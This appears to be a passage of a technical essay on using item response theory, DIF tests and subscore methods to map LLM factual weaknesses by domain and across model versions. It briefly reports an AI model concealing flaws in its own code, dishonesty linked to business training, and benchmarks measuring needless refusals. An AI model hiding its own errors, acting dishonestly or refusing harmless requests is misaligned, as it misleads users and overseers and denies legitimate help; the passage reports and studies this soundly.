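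The size of a sub-topic affects which questions a DIF test flags. Suppose that writing makes up a fifth of an English test and reading the rest, and that, relative to boys, girls are one unit better at writing than at reading. Among students with the same total, girls will be 0.8 units ahead in writing and 0.2 behind in reading. A DIF test will flag the writing questions and probably miss the reading ones, although both differences come from the same one-unit gap. A small subject in a factual benchmark, such as narcotics law within law, would stand out in the same way.

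This evidence is only suggestive, because Maeda and Lu interpreted lists of words and did not check whether the DIF went away when students were matched on sub-topic scores. Some influential words, such as "a" and "two", had no obvious meaning. They also warn that the relationship between words and DIF is a correlation. If "read the following story" predicts DIF, deleting those four words may not reduce it, because the cause may be that one group is better at reading stories. But the study gives another reason to keep some flagged questions, since deleting them all would remove the sub-topics in which the groups differ most.

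### Abilities across several safety benchmarks

Other studies look for abilities across collections of benchmarks. Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate curve to each of eight safety benchmarks, then analysed the resulting ability estimates for 134 models. One common factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them.

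- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, lies at the opposite end, with correlations of about −0.7 with both.
- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define this factor.
- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and Health-ORSC define this factor, which has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

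Truthfulness has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness. Models with equal overall safety scores could therefore differ widely in truthfulness, which makes that score a poor basis for matching models on factual questions. A tester who studies confabulation should match models by their scores on other factual questions.

The number and names of the factors are less certain. When Rivera and colleagues fitted several abilities directly to all the items, a second ability greatly improved predictions for held-out models. A third added about half as much improvement as the second, and a fourth added little. The model with two abilities had the best BIC. The researchers consider it safe to say only that there are at least two factors, and they describe the names as summaries rather than validated traits. "Truthfulness" is a particularly loose label because it depends on only two benchmarks,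 one of which, Do-Not-Answer, tests refusals of harmful requests.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyses differences within benchmarks as well as between them. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 open-weight models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labelling what any benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning, and found them again when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

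The safety benchmark WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that check for needless refusals. The harmful prompts depend mainly on safety, and the harmless ones more on general reasoning. Because the harmless prompts are only 11% of the benchmark, its total score still correlates much more strongly with safety than with reasoning (0.90 versus 0.14 in absolute value). A tester who checked only the total would miss the second ability. If two groups of models had the same WildJailbreak score but one reasoned better, the harmless prompts could show DIF in that group's favour even if none of them were faulty.

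BBQ, a test of social bias, is a more extreme case. Its score correlates at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety, so a low score may mean the model lost track of who did what in the question. HarmBench's copyright items were also distinct from the rest in Ai2's analysis. This supports the split Stewart and colleagues found, because Ai2 used different software and a different set of models.

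Ai2 reports that its statistical model correctly predicted 79% of held-out results, compared with 70% for a method that used only each language model's average score. Some of this gain must come from accounting for question difficulty, which a single-ability curve would also capture, so the comparison isn't evidence for a second ability. Ai2 also notes that a different choice of benchmarks could produce different abilities, and that all the language models in its data date from March 2025 or earlier.

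Even a stable dimension can have a misleading name. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores often reflect model size. Kearns instead uses a statistical model in which size affects abilities, abilities affect scores, and scores include measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this removed a dominant factor that seemed to reflect size. Larger models also tend to remember more obscure facts, so a dimension labeled "rare diseases" might mostly separate large models from small ones. A simple way to check is to compare models of similar size.

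### What is still untested on factual questions

The derivation and the rule for choosing matching scores apply to any benchmark with pass-or-fail scores, but the effects may differ in size. HarmBench combines refusing with memorizing, whereas factual subjects seem to have much more in common. If two abilities have the same spread and a correlation of 0.451, the figure for standard and copyright items, the typical difference between a model's standing in one and in the other is about 1.05 standard deviations. At 0.916, the median correlation that Xie and colleagues found between MMLU subjects, it is about 0.41. With a discrimination of 1, a difference of 0.41 would raise a 50% chance of passing to about 60%.

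A weakness of that size matters over hundreds of answers, but a dimension analysis could easily miss it. Adding an ability for each subject would improve predictions much less than separating copyright did on HarmBench, and with a hundred related language models the improvement might not exceed the noise. A statistical model with a single ability could then predict best even if some language models had real weaknesses, so that result would not show that each language model does as well in every subject as its overall ability predicts.

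No published study appears to have combined the two analyses on a factual benchmark. A tester would group the questions once by subject and once by type of answer, and fit an ability for each group. The tester would then use each grouping to predict the answers of model families left out when estimating the item parameters. For each left-out model, the tester could estimate its abilities from half of its answers and predict the other half. As in the DIF tests, the two steps of the item response tree would have to be kept separate. Otherwise willingness to answer becomes a second ability in every question, and a cautious developer's models could seem ignorant of the subjects in which they abstain most.

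## Estimating scores by domain and checking that they add information

After identifying which abilities a benchmark measures, the analyst estimates how far each model departs from its own overall level in each domain. A failure map is a table of these departures, with one row per model and one column per domain. The table is easy to make, but it is harder to tell whether a cell reflects the model's knowledge of the domain or only noise around its overall ability.

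### Making the map

The analyst works in four steps:

1. Fit the curve to all the questions and freeze the item parameters.
2. Estimate a separate ability for each model in each domain, with a prior that pulls the estimate towards the model's overall ability.
3. Subtract the model's average ability across the domains, which leaves its domain deviations.
4. Attach an interval to each deviation.

In step 2, the program looks for the domain ability θ_d that maximizes

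log-likelihood of the answers in the domain − (θ_d − θ)² / 2s²

where θ is the model's overall ability and s is the standard deviation of the prior. The smaller s is, the harder the prior pulls. The standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(I + 1/s²), where I is the Fisher information from the domain's questions.

The hypothetical model from the first section has θ = 1 and got 58 of 100 medical questions right, where the curve predicted 73. The table gives its deviation from θ, before step 3, under a weak and a strong prior. It also gives the deviation if there were only 14 medical questions and the model got 8 right.

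| Medical questions | Prior (s) | Deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | −0.67 | −1.07 to −0.28 |
| 100 | 0.4 | −0.54 | −0.90 to −0.18 |
| 14 | 3.2 | −0.69 | −1.74 to 0.35 |
| 14 | 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.89 to 0.40 |

With 14 questions, the choice of prior determines whether the weakness looks serious or slight, and both intervals include zero. A sensible value for s is the spread of true deviations across models, which the analyst can estimate from the data.

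These intervals are too narrow because they treat the item parameters and the overall ability as known. To get more realistic intervals, the analyst can resample whole model families, refit the curve each time and measure how much each deviation varies. Even correct intervals would produce false positives. A map of 100 models and 42 topics has 4,200 cells, and with a weak prior about 210 of their intervals would exclude zero by chance.

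### A map of reward models

Land and Bikel followed the first three steps for 114 models and 32 benchmark subsets. Their prior has a precision of 0.1 (s = 3.2), so it does little except prevent extreme estimates. They found that the six reward models in the panel do better on preference benchmarks than on factual ones, with typical deviations of 0.2 to 0.5. They call these deviations modest and suggest that the models specialize in a format. The test format also differed for the reward models, which scored each option instead of answering a written prompt.

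The size of a deviation depends on the mix of subsets, because step 3 subtracts a plain average. Of the 32 subsets, 25 test preferences and seven test facts or mathematics. A model one unit better on the preference subsets than on the others would get deviations of +0.22 and −0.78, respectively. With equal numbers of each kind, the deviations would be +0.5 and −0.5.

The same difference in ability also affects scores differently in different fits. Land and Bikel's first-stage discrimination for the grade-school mathematics questions is 8.3, far steeper than the 1 in the invented example. At 8.3, a drop of 0.3 in ability would cut a model's chance of success on a four-option question at its level from 63% to 31%, but would barely matter on much easier or harder questions. A map for deployers should therefore also give each deviation in percentage points, as the gap between the actual domain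 score and the score the curve predicts.

### When a domain score beats the total

A subscore is a score on one part of a test, and examiners have long argued about when to report one. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed deciding by comparing prediction errors, a method explained in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011). A test-taker's true subscore is the one they would get if the test had no random error. The examiner can estimate it from the observed subscore or from the total score, and should report the subscore only if the observed subscore gives the better estimate.

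The measure of accuracy is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), compared with giving everyone the average subscore. It is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one:

PRMSE of the subscore = reliability of the subscore

PRMSE of the total = r² × reliability of the total

Here r is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. The observed total can predict the true subscore better than the observed subscore does because it includes many more questions, even though most of them are about other domains.

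In one example, an imaginary candidate for primary-school teaching gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. The best estimate of the candidate's true mathematics score is 13.1 using the mathematics score alone, 18.3 using the total alone, and 14.4 using a weighted combination of both. The table shows how accurate each method is on the real exam on which the example is based, which has 30 questions per subject.

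| Subject | PRMSE, subscore | PRMSE, total | PRMSE, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes this check. Candidates' total scores predict how well they would do on another set of science questions better than their science scores do, and combining the two predicts it better still. Like the prior in step 2, the combination pulls an unreliable domain score towards what the rest of the test predicts. The drawback is that a model's medical score then depends partly on its answers about law, which deployers may find odd.

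### How often subscores fail

Subscores on human exams often fail Haberman's test for added value. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied the test to data from operational exams. According to Sinharay and colleagues, 16 of his 25 exams had no subscore that added value, though several of those 16 reported subscores anyway. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, from Cambridge Assessment, cites an analysis of 94 subtests from 25 exams, probably the same ones, in which 16 subtests added value. Sinharay's simulations suggest that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores, corrected for random error, below about 0.85.

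Having many questions in a domain doesn't guarantee that its subscore adds information beyond the total score. On one fifth-grade test, a 55-question vocabulary subscore had a reliability of 0.85, but the total score predicted the true subscore slightly better, at 0.87.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer a shortcut for test designers:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂

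where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ its corrected correlation with the rest of the test. A ratio above 1 favours reporting. With a correlation of 0.95, even a perfectly reliable subscore reaches only 1.02. The equation summarizes simulations of licensing exams, so it is a rough guide at best for language models, but it explains why highly correlated subjects are a problem.

Sinharay and colleagues also show what happens when people act on short subscores. They divided the mathematics and science questions of the teachers' exam into three equivalent forms, each with ten questions per subject. They then picked 384 candidates who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on the first form. On each of the other two forms, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Among 373 candidates with the opposite profile, about half did better in science, no more than a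 coin toss would give. (Mathematics scores were higher on average, which helped the first group and hurt the second.)

### How many questions a topic needs

At launch, AA-Omniscience had about 143 questions for each of its 42 topics, and its public sample has about 14. If a model gets half the questions in a topic right, the standard error of its topic score is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of questions. That is 4 percentage points for 143 questions and 13 points for 14 questions. The difference between two topic scores in the public sample would have a standard error of 19 points.

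This is why Jackson and colleagues warn against using the sample for single domains or topics, even though they chose its questions so that models' results would closely match those on the full set. For the revised benchmark of October 2026, Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between overall scores on public and private questions across 86 models. That doesn't show that scores on single topics match, because they average over far fewer questions and so are less stable. Jackson and colleagues also found that the overall index hardly changed over ten repetitions, but repeating the same 14 questions doesn't show how a model would do on 14 others.

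Haberman's test requires answers from many models, and nobody appears to have published it for a factuality benchmark. A rough calculation is still possible if we assume that models' overall abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and their domain deviations have one of 0.3. Abilities in two domains then correlate at 0.92, close to the median that Xie and colleagues found between MMLU subjects. We also assume that every question has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that matches the models' level. The last column of the table gives the reliability of the domain deviation itself, the share of its variation between models that is real.

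| Questions | PRMSE, domain or topic score | PRMSE, total | Reliability of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (topic, public sample) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 71 (topic, revised set) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 143 (topic, original set) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 100 (domain, public sample) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 500 (domain, revised set) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

A topic score needs about 40 questions to outperform the total score. The public sample has far fewer, and three-quarters of the variation in a topic column of its failure map would be noise. The revised set has enough, with 71, but if the true correlation between topics were 0.95, the threshold would rise to about 72.

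The last column matters most for a failure map, and it is stricter than Haberman's test. A topic score can be an excellent estimate of ability in the topic because it mostly measures general ability, while the difference between topic ability and general ability remains noisy. Sinharay and colleagues expect such differences to have low reliability on existing human exams too.

Whether a topic score adds information also depends on which models the analyst compares. If the panel runs from tiny models to the best available, the total score predicts nearly all the differences in topic scores. A deployer usually chooses among models of similar strength. If their overall abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 20 questions, because the total would predict any one topic score much less accurately. The reliability of the deviations would stay the same.

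The comparison of PRMSEs is uncertain because it relies on sample estimates, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores their variability. This may not matter much with thousands of exam candidates, but with a hundred related language models it could easily reverse the conclusion about a borderline topic. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to use standard statistical tests to check whether a subscore's advantage in PRMSE is larger than chance would produce. An analyst would have to adapt these tests to account for model families.

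### Three laboratories in the lead

AA-Omniscience's launch results from November 2025 look like strong evidence that models differ by domain. On the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose models by task rather than by overall score.

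When the top models have similar overall scores, the leader can change from one domain to another without much specialization. Opus had an overall index of 4.8, and Grok 4's published accuracy and hallucination rate imply an index of about 0. With around 1,000 questions per domain, the difference between two such models has a standard error of nearly 4 points, if their results on each question are independent. If Opus were truly 4.8 points better in every domain, Grok 4 would still lead in two or more of the six about one time in eight by chance. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which reduces the standard error and makes chance a less likely explanation. The domain differences are therefore probably real, but the list of winners doesn't show how large they are.

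The index also mixes a model's knowledge with its tendency to answer. Grok 4 may have led in health because it had more medical knowledge or because it guessed less often there.

### Does the readiness to guess vary too?

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its main benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more turns of conversation. Models have to cite sources, and a model with web search checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. The table shows hallucination rates, in percent, for two strong models from late 2025.

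| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

The large differences between columns don't show that the models are weak in medicine. Fan and colleagues count false or unsupported claims in three of the domains, but in coding they count whole responses that contain at least one invented package, function or argument. With web search, Opus did about equally well in all four domains, so much of its apparent weakness in medicine and research came from working without the sources.

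Comparing models within a column is fairer. Without search, Opus's rate was 9 to 12 points higher than GPT-5.2's in the three domains with citations and 6.5 points lower in coding. A failure map would show this kind of relative strength, though it could reflect the different scoring rule as much as the subject.

To test whether the domain itself matters, Fan and colleagues used a separate set of 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science. The questions in geography, history and science concern facts that are either extremely obscure or made up. For the arts and research, they wrote 50 questions about little-known real works and 50 about invented ones, using the same templates for both. They concluded that hallucination did not seem to depend on the domain. Whether the work existed did matter, because models often abstained on invented works but tended to guess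 about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training data, and that these traces lead models to guess.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Fan and colleagues asked questions that models could hardly ever answer, so their test mostly measures how models respond when they lack the answer. AA-Omniscience also measures their knowledge. If a model can correctly answer 60% of law questions and 30% of medical ones, and guesses wrongly on half of the rest in both domains, it will confabulate on 20% of the law questions and 35% of the medical ones. Its index will be 40 in law and −5 in medicine. But its tendency to guess is the same in both domains, and its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is 50% in both.

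Knowledge varies by domain, but there is only weak evidence that the readiness to guess does not. With 50 questions in a category, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so two domains would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging over several models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they all answer the same 50 questions. The test also left out law and medicine, where deployers have most reason to worry. Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted invented things far more often in some subjects than in others, although their method of inventing names also differed from subject to subject.

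Familiarity could also produce differences between domains even if the subject has no effect of its own. If models guess most about things they half know, they will guess more in domains with many such things. In the coding part of the main benchmark, GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of responses about Python but 62% of those about Elixir, a much less common language. Fan and colleagues see this as possible further evidence that niche knowledge is the problem, but a deployer who works in Elixir would face the higher rate whatever the cause.

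Artificial Analysis could test the idea on a much larger scale with the answers it already has. Its domain chart shows only the index. Separate charts for accuracy and hallucination rate would show whether the hallucination rate is as flat across domains as the controlled test suggests. It would be better to make two failure maps from the two steps of the item response tree, one for willingness to answer and one for accuracy when answering. The accuracy map would have wider intervals, because abstentions provide no information about accuracy. A model that answers 44% of a topic's 71 questions gives only about 31 answers, below the threshold of 40 in the calculation above.

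A new controlled test would need the same mix of invented and obscure questions in every domain, with names invented in the same way. It would need about 400 questions per domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in guessing between two domains.

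## Checking whether domain results hold for the next model version

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 led in health. A year later, newer models from Google and Anthropic led the benchmark. The old domain results can help a deployer choose among the new models only if strengths and weaknesses carry over from one version to the next.

### A test of persistence

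To find out whether they do, an analyst would need to:

1. Ask both versions the same questions several times each, with the same prompt, settings and grader.
2. Estimate both versions' abilities on one scale.
3. Calculate each version's domain deviations.
4. Correlate the two sets of deviations and correct the result for noise.

Repeating the questions averages out the chance variation in a model's answers. It doesn't reduce the error from having only 71 or so questions on a topic, which lowers the correlation between versions. The usual correction is

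corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of old map × reliability of new map)

If the observed correlation is 0.40 and both maps have a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.6, or about 0.67. That reliability is realistic, since the earlier calculation gave 0.62 for a topic with 71 questions. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then mean that the real strengths and weaknesses had mostly carried over. But a deployer has only the noisy map, so predictions from it have to use the uncorrected 0.40. If deviations have the same spread in both versions, an estimate of −0.68 for the old version predicts only about −0.27 for the new one.

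One pair of versions isn't enough to tell whether domain results hold for the next version. With 42 topics, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.63, so the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1. Pooling five pairs would narrow the corrected range to roughly 0.47 to 0.85, if the results for different topics and pairs are independent.

Giving both versions the same questions can also inflate the correlation. If the new version inherits several wrong dates from the old one, both will look weak in history, even if they would do well on other history questions. To avoid this, the analyst can compute the old version's deviations from half of each topic's questions and the new version's from the other half. Using half as many questions lowers the reliability per topic from 0.62 to about 0.45.

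The correlation also does not measure the size of the deviations. If an update halved every deviation, the correlation would still be 1, so the analyst should report how much each deviation changed as well.

### Linking scales when questions drift

Two versions of one model are too few to estimate the item parameters for step 2. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) notes that a developer can track a single model on a custom benchmark, but that psychometric models need many test-takers. The simplest solution is to take the item difficulties and discriminations from an earlier fit to many models and hold them fixed for both versions.

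Those values eventually go out of date, and the analyst has to refit the curve to newer models. The new fit sets the average ability to 0 again, even if the newer models are much better. The analyst uses anchor items to measure how far the scale has moved. In this invented example, the new group of models is 0.8 units more able than the old one, but question E has leaked into the newer models' training data.

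| Anchor item | Difficulty, old fit | Difficulty, new fit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| E | 1.0 | −1.3 | 2.3 |

To put the new abilities on the old scale, the analyst adds the typical shift to each. The median shift, 0.8, is the correct value. Adding the mean shift, 1.1, would make every new model look 0.3 units too able. If the two fits also use different units, the analyst has to rescale the abilities before adding the shift.

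Question E shows item parameter drift, a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination that the test-takers' ability doesn't explain. This drift is differential item functioning between model generations. Leaks can cause it, and so can a change in the law that makes the answer key outdated, because better-informed models then start to fail the question.

An error of 0.3 in every domain cancels out of the domain deviations, but drift within one domain doesn't. Suppose the next version of the hypothetical model from the first section has the same abilities, 1 overall and 0.32 in medicine. If 30 of the 100 medical questions have leaked and become 1.5 units easier, the new version will get about 66 right instead of 58. If we still use the old difficulties to estimate its ability, its medical deviation will seem to have shrunk from −0.68 to −0.32.

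An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real improvement as drift. If newer models have learned more medicine, all the medical questions will become easier together, and correcting for drift will remove that improvement from the map. As in tests for DIF, the choice of anchors determines whether the change looks like improvement or drift. New, unpublished medical questions can help distinguish the two, because real knowledge should improve results on those too.

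### Two updates, question by question

No published study appears to have run the whole test on a factuality benchmark. The closest is *Beyond the Mean*, in which Cacioli compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B. Each model answered 2,000 questions, ten times each, from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

Cacioli adapted a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. A question counts as changed if its pass rate differs between versions by more than 1.96 standard errors. In both pairs, that means a difference of at least two answers out of ten.

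| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Questions left out because they could not show a change | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Improved, share of the rest | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Worsened, share of the rest | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| Domain with more losses than gains | Physics | Law |
| Gains per loss in that domain | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The small overall gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points are therefore the net result of much larger gains and losses. For the Llama pair, one answer per question at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that the ten-answer method counted as changed. Three answers per question would have been enough for a reliability of 0.90.

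The method counts some noise as change, however, because it uses the same standard error for every question. If a model has an even chance of passing a question, two sets of ten answers from it will differ by two or more passes about half the time, and by five or more only about 4% of the time. Among the changed Qwen questions, the median change was nine answers out of ten, so noise can't explain most of those changes. The Llama changes were smaller, with a median of five.

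The Llama counts also conflict. The table's percentages imply that 591 questions changed, but those for the full benchmark imply 426. Cacioli compared the counts with 1,000 random permutations of the version labels and reported that Llama's gains and losses each exceeded the chance limit of 229. That limit is about what coin tosses for 426 questions would give, but the full-benchmark percentages imply 220 gains and 206 losses, both below the limit. Swapping labels also turns gains into losses without affecting how many questions changed, so this check seems to test whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes exceed noise.

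Questions that the old version usually failed tended to improve, and those it usually passed tended to get worse. Cacioli attributes this to regression towards the middle, since a question near 0% can only go up and one near 100% can only go down. Guessing probably contributes too, because Qwen tends to choose the same option every time, so a lucky guess can look like ten correct answers. If Qwen 2.5 guessed at random among ten options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 120 of its right answers were luck. An update that reshuffled the guesses would make about 110 of those wrong, which would account for 110 of the 254 observed losses without any loss of knowledge.

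Regression alone wouldn't produce losses in physics for one family and in law for the other, and the mix of gains and losses differed significantly between domains in both pairs. The evidence that Qwen got worse at law is weaker. If the changed questions were spread evenly over the four domains, 0.80 gains per loss would mean about 62 gains and 78 losses, a gap that chance would produce nearly one time in five. Llama's loss in physics is less likely to be due to chance, but it is the more extreme of two results picked from eight.

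The changes on individual questions had a correlation of only 0.11 across the two families, so a deployer can't use the effects of one family's update to predict those of another's. This figure doesn't show whether a weakness persists within a family. Checking that would require each version's domain deviations. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may change differently.

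### Three generations of four model lines

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models through three generations each. It tested them on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety, with 200 fixed items per benchmark and three prompts. Benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between one generation and the next. In simulations where the models did not change, sampling error alone produced an average change of 2.2 points. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 transitions (47.5%).

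A large average change could still leave each line's relative strengths intact. Fan, Li and colleagues did not report a check of this, but the published scores allow a rough one. Subtracting each model's average and each benchmark's average from the scores within each generation leaves something like domain deviations. These deviations have a correlation of 0.33 between the first and second generations and −0.05 between the second and third. Correcting for noise would not raise these figures much, because each score comes from 600 responses. But each correlation rests on only 12 independent values, so the true figures could be much higher or lower.

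Part of the instability may come from the test format. On TruthfulQA, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Without that fall, the average change on TruthfulQA would be slightly positive instead of −3.1 points. The models could write at most 64 tokens (pieces of words), and one of the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. A newer model that reasons longer could reach that limit before answering, and the scoring program would then pick up the wrong letter.

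The study has other limits. No model had more than 12 billion parameters, four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and the researchers did not keep the answers to individual items. Their modest, well-supported recommendation is to test each new release again instead of reusing its predecessor's scores.

### Predicting negative flips

If a deployer could tell which correct answers an update is likely to make wrong, it could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs of negative flips, which are items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 named the howler monkey.

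They studied five updates within model families, plus the bigger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. For each question they recorded signals such as the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities differed. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

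On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence predicted flips well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, when the test included only questions the old model had answered correctly. A deployer doesn't know which questions those are. On all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong, which are not flips.

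Differences between the versions were more useful for programming and hard mathematics, but no signal worked best everywhere. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, about three of 164 programming problems (1.8 percentage points). In the other two, switching back repaired some flips but also lost some of the new model's correct answers, which offset most or all of the repairs.

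The signals require access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The study did not break down the flips by subject, but an analyst could use its data to test whether the old version's domain deviations help predict flips in the new one, at least on MMLU-Pro, where the questions have subject labels.

For confabulation, it also matters whether the new version replaces a right answer with a wrong one or with "I don't know." Both are negative flips, but "I don't know" doesn't mislead anyone. These multiple-choice tests have no option to abstain, so they can't distinguish the two.

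### When the benchmark or grader changes

Scores can also move because the test has changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that most leading models already answered correctly, along with the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and fixed ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the revised version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new dataset rather than to worse models.

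Removing saturated questions from a benchmark can alter a failure map even if no model changes. Suppose a model scores 70% in history, where half the questions are saturated and it passes all of those. It scores 50% in law, where only a tenth are saturated, and it passes those too. Without the saturated questions, its scores fall to 40% in history and 44% in law, so history becomes its worse subject. An item response curve would largely correct for this, because the saturated questions already had low difficulties.

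To separate changes in the model from changes in the test, an analyst needs four results. The table gives invented accuracies for law.

| | Old benchmark | Revised benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 52% |
| New model | 66% | 57% |

The new model scores 4 or 5 points higher than the old one on either version of the test, but revising the test lowered scores by 9 or 10 points. Comparing the old model's original score with the new model's latest one therefore shows a fall from 62% to 57%.

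Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of models' overall scores on both versions of AA-Omniscience. Models that took both tests can link them as anchor items do, because the models' knowledge hasn't changed. To link the domains, the company would have to compare the same models' scores in each one. Its new public questions can also help detect leaks. At launch, models scored only 0.2 points lower on average on the public questions than on the private ones. If later models do clearly better on the public set, those questions have probably entered their training data.

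A new version of the grader can have a similar effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade essays and compared five pairs of successive versions. The average grade shifted significantly in all five, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Calibrating on essays with human grades reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1. Grading an essay requires more judgement than checking a date, so the shifts on a factual benchmark should be smaller. But even a small change in how a grader treats shortened version numbers, for example, could look like an improvement in software knowledge. A tester who has stored the old model's answers can rule this out by grading them again with the new grader.

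Regular checks on a small fixed set can catch such changes early. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Each model version passes and fails its own pattern of items, so a fixed set of questions can also reveal that a provider has changed the model behind its API without telling customers.

### Did dropping business training make Claude more honest?

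Changes to training can also alter how often a model confabulates. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.8 more honest at least partly by removing fine-tuning in business. The article also raises the question of which other "knowledge domains" make a model less honest when it is trained on them. If that reading were right, a developer could make a model confabulate less by teaching it less about certain subjects.

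Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 supports only part of this. The previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. In this passage, Anthropic is explaining Opus 4.8's results in a simulated retail business, where it behaved better but earned less because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The training concerned how to act in business, and the passage doesn't suggest that knowing facts about business makes a model dishonest.

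Anthropic reports the results on factual questions in a separate section, without mentioning the removed training. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of wrong answers among six Claude models on all four benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience. Anthropic says the model achieved this mainly by abstaining when uncertain. The model's net scores did not differ significantly from those of Opus 4.7. In its launch announcement, Anthropic illustrates the model's honesty with a coding result instead. Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. To show that the business training affected confabulation, Anthropic would have to compare otherwise identical models with and without that training on factual questions.

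In terms of the item response tree, the update from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 seems mainly to have lowered the model's tendency to answer. Such a change could reduce confabulation in every domain while leaving the model's knowledge much the same. An analyst should therefore check separately whether each of the two maps still holds, because a weakness in medical knowledge could remain after an update that makes the model far less likely to guess.

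## Using domain results to choose and supervise a deployed model

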